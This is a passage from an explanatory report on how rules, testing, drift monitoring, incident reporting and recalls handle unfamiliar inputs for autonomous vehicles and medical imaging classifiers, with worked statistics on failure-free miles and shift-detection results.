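On April 28, 2026, California made the biggest change to its rules since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to the California State Assembly (2026). The state had first proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, while assistants must hold a valid driving licence (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Both groups must also have training, according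 to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The agent who answered "No" in Austin might have met all these conditions, which do not determine how a car's question is worded or whether the car needs a second opinion before passing a school bus.

### Imaging devices

The developer of an imaging device has to state its intended use, and regulators judge the evidence against that statement. If the statement covers only adults, the developer makes no claim about how the device performs on children. But this limit protects a child only if the hospital's software blocks the scan or the staff know about the limit, and staff often can't tell whether a tool is suitable for children.

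US rules for triage software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans come close to requiring a fallback. The software must not remove scans from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. The labelling must also describe the patients the software is intended for, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail. Under these rules, scans without a flag can still wait longer when flagged scans move ahead of them.

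The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers describe their training data, test on patients who represent the intended use, report results for subgroups and plan for changes in performance. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft contains no general rule that a classifier must abstain on unfamiliar scans.

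A company can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the company will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A plan could specify how to set a new threshold for a new scanner, including how many confirmed cancers the test needs. In Grampian, however, the change was in the hospitals' machines, so a plan would have helped only after somebody noticed the change.

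The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and finally through warnings to users. It doesn't specifically require classifiers to abstain. The EU's AI Act goes further on human oversight, requiring developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since July 27 had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

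The texts differ in what they require when a system meets something it can't handle:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Manage the risk and justify the method |
| UN regulation | Not yet in force | Safe fallback |
| Chinese standard | New types from July 2027 | Minimum risk manoeuvre |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Full scheme planned for late 2027 | Operator responds if nobody in the car is responsible |
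| California's remote staff rules | In force | Qualified people, no set method of deciding |
| US triage software rules | In force | Ordinary care stays the default |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Reduce the risk |
| EU AI Act | Devices from August 2028 | Human oversight |

None of these rules specifically requires a classifier to withhold its answer because an image is unlike its training data. The driving rules mostly require a fallback when there is a fault, the driver doesn't respond or the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain. SMIRK's construction worker was well inside that domain, so he would not have triggered a rule of this kind.

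### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a system fails at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability that it drives $m$ miles without a failure is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a developer needs enough failure-free miles to make this probability 5% or less:

$$m \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million miles takes about 3 million miles of driving without a failure. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to 4.7 million miles, and two failures raise it to 6.3 million. Fifty test cars that each drove 150 miles a day would need 400 days to cover 3 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 would need about a week, but a system running in that many cars is already in public use.

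To show a lower death rate than human drivers in the US, a developer would need roughly 270 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet had driven about that far by June 2026, but with many versions of its software, and strictly the count restarts with each version. Waymo traced its school-bus violations to a software release in August 2025, so lawful stops before that release could not have revealed the fault.

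A developer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies because a change was small, but that claim needs its own evidence. Engineers can replay recorded drives through the old and new versions of the software and examine every difference. But if the new version would have braked earlier, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted. The comparison is easier for stored scans because a scan doesn't change in response to the software.

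Miles driven are also a poor measure of safety in rare situations. Showing that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes requires it to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one, however many miles it drives. Likewise, showing that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of pneumomediastinum cases requires about 300 confirmed cases without a miss. Sanayei and colleagues had only 20 X-rays in their whole group of unusual findings.

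### Simulated and staged rare cases

Developers respond to this shortage of rare cases by staging them on test tracks, collecting difficult scans from archives, or simulating them. If an odd arrangement of cones turns up once in 100,000 miles, a car will encounter it about 30 times in 3 million miles, while a simulator can produce thousands of variations in a day.

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo says the simulator produces both camera and lidar data, and that engineers can change a scene with a written description, rearrange the road users or make the car take a different path. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Because Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of video, the simulator can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. This is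 an advance on SMIRK's simulator, in which engineers had to script every object.

A generated scene can look realistic and still give a car inaccurate sensor data. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise, such as lidar reflections, poorly, and that some physical properties need tests on real hardware. For example, simulated floodwater may look convincing even if its lidar returns differ from those of real water. Developers can check for such errors by simulating scenes they have also recorded, but they cannot do this for an event that nobody has recorded.

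Even a perfect simulator would leave a gap. The overall failure rate has two parts:

$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i \, p_i + \lambda_{\text{unlisted}}$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the car meets situation $i$ per mile, and $p_i$ is how often it then fails. Simulation can measure $p_i$ for every situation on the developer's list, but it can't measure failures in unlisted situations. Suppose the target is one failure per million miles, and the listed situations account for 0.2 failures per million miles. The developer still has to show that unlisted situations cause fewer than 0.8 per million, which takes about 3.7 million real miles without such a failure. Simulation has made the car safer by exposing faults, but it has not reduced the driving needed to prove the overall rate.

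Developers can at least estimate how incomplete their list is. A method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. If engineers have logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 200 of them are the only example of their kind, the estimate is that about 2% of future unusual encounters will be of a new kind. The result depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into kinds, and it holds only while the cars stay on similar roads. It also doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be.

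Invented cases can partly stand in for unforeseen ones if they test a general response. Developers don't have to foresee a pickup being towed backwards if the car reliably slows down for any large object whose movement doesn't match its predictions. To make such a test informative, they must keep some kinds of invented object out of training, as the SMIRK team did with its cubes and pyramids. They must also test unusual examples of things the system must not ignore, such as the construction worker in SMIRK's tests, without whom its detector would have looked far better than it was.

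The result of a simulated test also depends on what the testers count as a failure. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the water, slowed and drove on. A simulated flood would have exposed that fault only if the test required the car to stop.

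## Monitoring and correction after release

A situation that arises once in 10 million miles has about a 26% chance of occurring in 3 million miles of testing. A fleet that has driven 270 million miles will have met it 27 times on average. Developers therefore find most rare inputs after release, when most of the driving happens. Some inputs don't exist before release, such as mammograms from scanner software that hasn't been written yet, so developers can't test a classifier on them.

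To learn from unfamiliar inputs, a company or hospital has to record the system's errors and also when it abstained, when it passed a decision to a person, and what happened next. If Waymo logged only that an agent had replied in time, the question about the Austin school bus would count as a successful escalation, even though the car drove past children boarding the bus.

Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose a similar record for medical AI. Each report would include the software version, the condition of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response and the effect on the patient. Where possible, it would also include the number of cases the software had handled, since ten missed cancers in 1,000 scans is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000. They also propose that hospitals track how often the software abstains or receives OOD inputs.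 They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their scheme in practice.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' method

The guidance that the Royal College of Radiologists published for British hospitals in March 2026 begins with an inventory of software. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required hospitals to register software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The register lists the company, the product, its current version, the year it was first installed and the year the current version went into use. The College suggests adding other AI devices.

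This list alone would not have explained the jump in Grampian, where the mammography machines' software changed while the classifier stayed the same. To trace a change in results to its cause, a hospital also needs a record of every scanner's software versions, with exact dates.

The College then recommends monitoring people (whether staff use the software as intended), process (whether the software receives all the relevant scans and returns results promptly) and product (whether it detects findings accurately). Even if a classifier detects findings accurately, the hospital may fail to send it some of the scans that staff assume it has checked.

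The College gives the example of an audit of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It starts with a silent trial, in which the software analyses real patients' X-rays but clinicians don't see the results. The hospital can then calculate the "enhanced detection rate", which is the percentage of patients with a collapsed lung whom the software flagged but radiologists missed. If 200 patients had a collapsed lung and the software flagged six whom radiologists had missed, the rate would be 3%.

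In the simplest version of the audit, staff review every X-ray that the software flagged. This measures false alarms but cannot reveal missed disease. A fuller version searches all the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs and compares them with the software's results, and an expert settles disagreements. If neither the software nor the report identifies a collapsed lung, the software's result is counted as correct. If radiologists and software miss the same 10% of cases, the software's measured sensitivity will be 100%. Pathology results or the patient's later history can expose some of these shared errors, and the College prefers them as a reference where they exist.

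After the software goes live, how often radiologists disagree with it becomes a less reliable sign of its accuracy. Radiologists who see the software's result may defer to it, a tendency called automation bias, so disagreement can fall even as both become less accurate. For an independent comparison, a hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of X-rays before they see the software's result.

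The College gives the example of disagreement between software and humans rising from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. It suggests that such a rise could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until the hospital understands the cause. A rise of this size is more likely to occur by chance when the audits are small. If the true rate stayed at 5.5%, two audits of 100 cases each would differ by at least five percentage points about one time in six. With 500 cases each, they would differ by that much less than one time in 1,000. The disagreement rate also doesn't show whether the software or the human was wrong, so the hospital has to review the cases to find out. The College leaves sample sizes and thresholds to local departments, which can suspend the software while they investigate.

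### Detecting drift without labels

Audits are slow because someone has to establish the correct diagnosis. A hospital can check for drift (a distribution shift that develops during use) much sooner by comparing new inputs or outputs with old ones.

The simplest tool is a control chart. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes how a hospital plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic leaves its normal range. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans a week and normally flags 10% of them. Random variation alone would almost always keep the weekly rate between about 7% and 13%, so a rate of 25% would set off an alarm in the first week. A wider range causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect small changes.

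A control chart detects change, so it misses a fault that was there from the first day. If ProFound AI's scores on Philips machines had always been too low, the chart would have shown a flat line, but comparing machines would have revealed the difference. *TRIAGE* warns that averages can also hide drift in a small group of patients. If the flag rate starts at 10% for all patients and falls to 2% in a group that makes up 5% of them, the overall rate falls only to 9.6%.

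*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested more sensitive methods on 130,486 photographs of the retina from California. The classifier trained for the study to grade diabetic retinopathy had a sensitivity to disease needing referral that ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. A change in the mix of patients could therefore alter its performance even if every photograph resembled some of the training data. An OOD detector that examines one image at a time would not flag such a change.

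The team simulated changes of this kind by drawing the "new" photographs from a single subgroup, such as patients who also had other eye diseases. They then compared three tests, none of which needs diagnoses for the new photographs:

- A classifier-based test trains a second network to tell old photographs from new ones. If it beats guessing on photographs held back from its training, the two sets differ.
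- A kernel test learns a measure of distance between the two sets.
- An output test compares the distribution of the original classifier's outputs before and after. It doesn't have to train on new photographs.

The classifier-based test did best overall. With 1,000 training photographs from each set, it detected the simulated changes at these rates:

| New photographs | 50 test photographs | 100 | 500 |
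|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the lowest acceptable image quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Only women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The team had set the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the result in the last row is no better than chance. It took 30,000 training photographs to detect the change to only women 79% of the time. Photographs too poor to interpret were much easier to detect, and about 150 from each set were enough. The output test did as well as the classifier-based one at detecting patients with other eye diseases, but it could not detect some subtler changes. An output test would probably have been enough in Grampian, where the scores themselves had jumped.

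These simulations replaced the whole population at once. Real changes are often partial, and Koch and colleagues found that weaker shifts are harder to detect. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A hospital that ran an independent test every week at a 5% false-alarm rate would average two or three false alarms a year.

A detected shift may be harmless. In this study, the classifier's sensitivity was higher for patients with other eye diseases than for those without, although its overall accuracy was lower. None of these tests can detect a change in the labelling rule, such as a new definition of disease, because only new labels can reveal it.

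### What US device reports and recalls show

The FDA relies largely on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to monitor medical devices after release. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Many did not involve imaging, and the two largest groups concerned a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes.

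The paper attributes more than 98% of the 943 reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product categories account for only 776 reports, or 82%, so four devices cannot account for more. The reports are still clearly concentrated, perhaps because a few manufacturers report diligently. All 943 lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date.

The larger problem is that the reporting system was built around individual events. If a classifier gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of disease and only 30 have it, the classifier is badly miscalibrated. No single case would reveal this, because one in five patients given an 80% probability should be healthy even when the classifier is well calibrated. Babic and colleagues point out that this kind of drift is not in itself a reportable event. The reports also omit how often hospitals used each device,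 so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

Device recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a product, provide a second record. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Of the 692 radiology devices, they had recalled 30. They had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware faults can be easier to notice than classifier mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that standalone classifiers make fewer mistakes.

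Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Much of this gap may come from other differences between the devices. In an adjusted model, a typical radiology product with no reported problems had an estimated one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Problems with how people used a device were associated with about three times the recall risk, but that estimate was also imprecise.

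Other recall counts differ because they cover different devices and periods. The Radiology Business article *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of the recalls to software. Its examples include scans that went missing or went to several patients, which are serious faults but not classification errors.

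In that study, manufacturers recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reported adverse events and 26 of the 655 without. A report is therefore a useful warning, but most of the recalled devices (26 of 40) had none.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate AI devices in use, including by detecting changes in their inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). In August 2026 it asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

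In November ECRI, a nonprofit, said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the tracking framework. ECRI's head urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. None of these steps yet requires hospitals to measure a classifier's error rate.

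### Crash reports, investigations and safety recalls

Carmakers face stricter reporting duties, but these begin with a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to named manufacturers and operators, of which there were 106 in May 2026. It covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS or a Level 2 driver assistance system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, even if it has not verified the facts:

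| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | None |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | None |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | None |

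A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025, and it took effect that June. It runs for three years from the date of issue, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The order does not cover near misses because it defines a crash as a physical impact. According to Waymo, the closed-lane entries behind its November recall involved no collisions, so the order did not require reports of them. It also did not require a report of the car that passed the loading school bus in Austin. The Royal College of Radiologists sets a broader rule for British hospitals, telling them to report events that almost caused an injury.

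The order also does not require companies to report requests for remote assistance unless a reportable crash follows. Even then, a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would need these details most to judge whether the ADS had encountered something unfamiliar.

Several organisations asked for changes to the order in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect total mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies. It can request such data when it investigates, as it did when it asked Waymo about remote agents and school buses.

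An investigation can also start from complaints or news reports. NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if it finds cause for concern, as it did with Tesla's visibility monitor. Manufacturers must also report safety defects themselves, whether or not anyone has crashed. They have five working days to notify NHTSA, starting only once they determine that a defect exists. After a recall, NHTSA can open a query into whether the remedy worked, the stage Waymo's school-bus recall has reached.

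### Three kinds of repair

A developer can change the software, restrict where people use it, or give a person a larger part in its decisions. Each has been tried or proposed for both cars and scans:

| Repair | Driving | Imaging | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the software | Uber kept an object's track history when its label changed | Kheiron set a threshold for each version of the scanner software | Developers have found the cause |
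| Narrow the conditions | Waymo took its cars off freeways | A screening programme stops using a tool on one make of machine | Someone can identify the excluded conditions in time |
| Add human help | An agent confirms whether a bus's signals are active | A radiologist reads the scans the software can't assess | The case reaches a person who answers correctly |

Narrowing the conditions in which a system is used is usually the best first response to a failure, because it works before anyone knows the cause. It works less well when the condition is hard to predict, as Waymo found when its flood restrictions relied on weather alerts. It also means some people lose the service, including patients who then wait longer for a person to read their scans.

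Human agents can help only when the system detects its own uncertainty. Suppose a fleet would enter ten closed lanes a month without assistance. If the cars request help before six of those entries and agents answer correctly 99% of the time, about four entries remain. Perfect agents would barely lower that number, because the cars never request help with the other four.

Only a software change can remove the fault without restricting the service, but it can also create new faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. Retraining carries the same risk, because adding many pictures of cones may change how the classifier labels other objects. It is therefore sensible to restrict use at once, then correct the software, and lift the restriction only when there is evidence that the correction works.

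### Whether fleet learning closes the gap

Fleet learning means using one car's experience to improve every other car. A company can install a correction across thousands of vehicles within days or weeks, whereas a human driver who learns to handle an odd junction teaches nobody else. However, sharing software is not enough to eliminate unfamiliar situations, even with a very large fleet.

A company has to notice an error before it can correct it. A car that requests help or brakes hard leaves an obvious record, but one that misreads a scene with high confidence may record an ordinary trip. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without the company learning from these errors. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on the school buses.

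New situations also keep arriving. Suppose 2% of a fleet's unusual encounters are of a new kind, and this share halves each time the total number of encounters grows tenfold. Reducing the share to 0.2% would take about 2,100 times as many encounters. If the company also ran ten times as many cars by the time the share had first halved, its cars would meet five times as many new kinds each day, so engineers would have more new problems to investigate even though each mile would be safer.

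Finally, the correction has to work on cases that differ from the one that prompted it. Waymo's closed-lane entries and school-bus violations both recurred after software updates, so installing a correction on every car does not guarantee that it solves the problem.

Hospitals run different versions of a classifier on different scanners, and they may not know for years which cases it missed. Sebin and Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so corrections do reach hospitals. But a classifier retrained on one hospital's scans may still be no more accurate on another's.

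To show that a correction generalised, a company would have to define the failure before testing and count how often it could have occurred. For school buses, that means counting every stopped bus the cars met as well as every violation. If the cars had passed one in 200 stopped buses before the update, the company would need about 6,000 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 2,000. Replaying the original incident is a useful check, but it shows only that the software can now handle that incident.

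The test should also include places and arrangements that engineers did not use to develop the correction. For closed lanes, they could hold back all recordings from one city, then test different cone spacings there at night and in rain. They should also count needless stops, since a car that never enters a lane with a cone in it would pass a test that counted only entries into closed lanes. If the old software is safe enough to keep running, installing the update on a random half of the fleet first would separate its effect from changes in season or roadworks.

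Kheiron's threshold for version 1.8 may be wrong for the next version, but its method of setting thresholds could still work. A hospital could test the method at its next scanner upgrade by upgrading one machine first, running the classifier on that machine's images without using the results in patient care, and setting a new threshold from some of the confirmed cases. If that threshold gave an acceptable screening recall rate and missed few cancers among the remaining cases, the hospital would have evidence that the method carries over before any patient on the upgraded machines depended on it.
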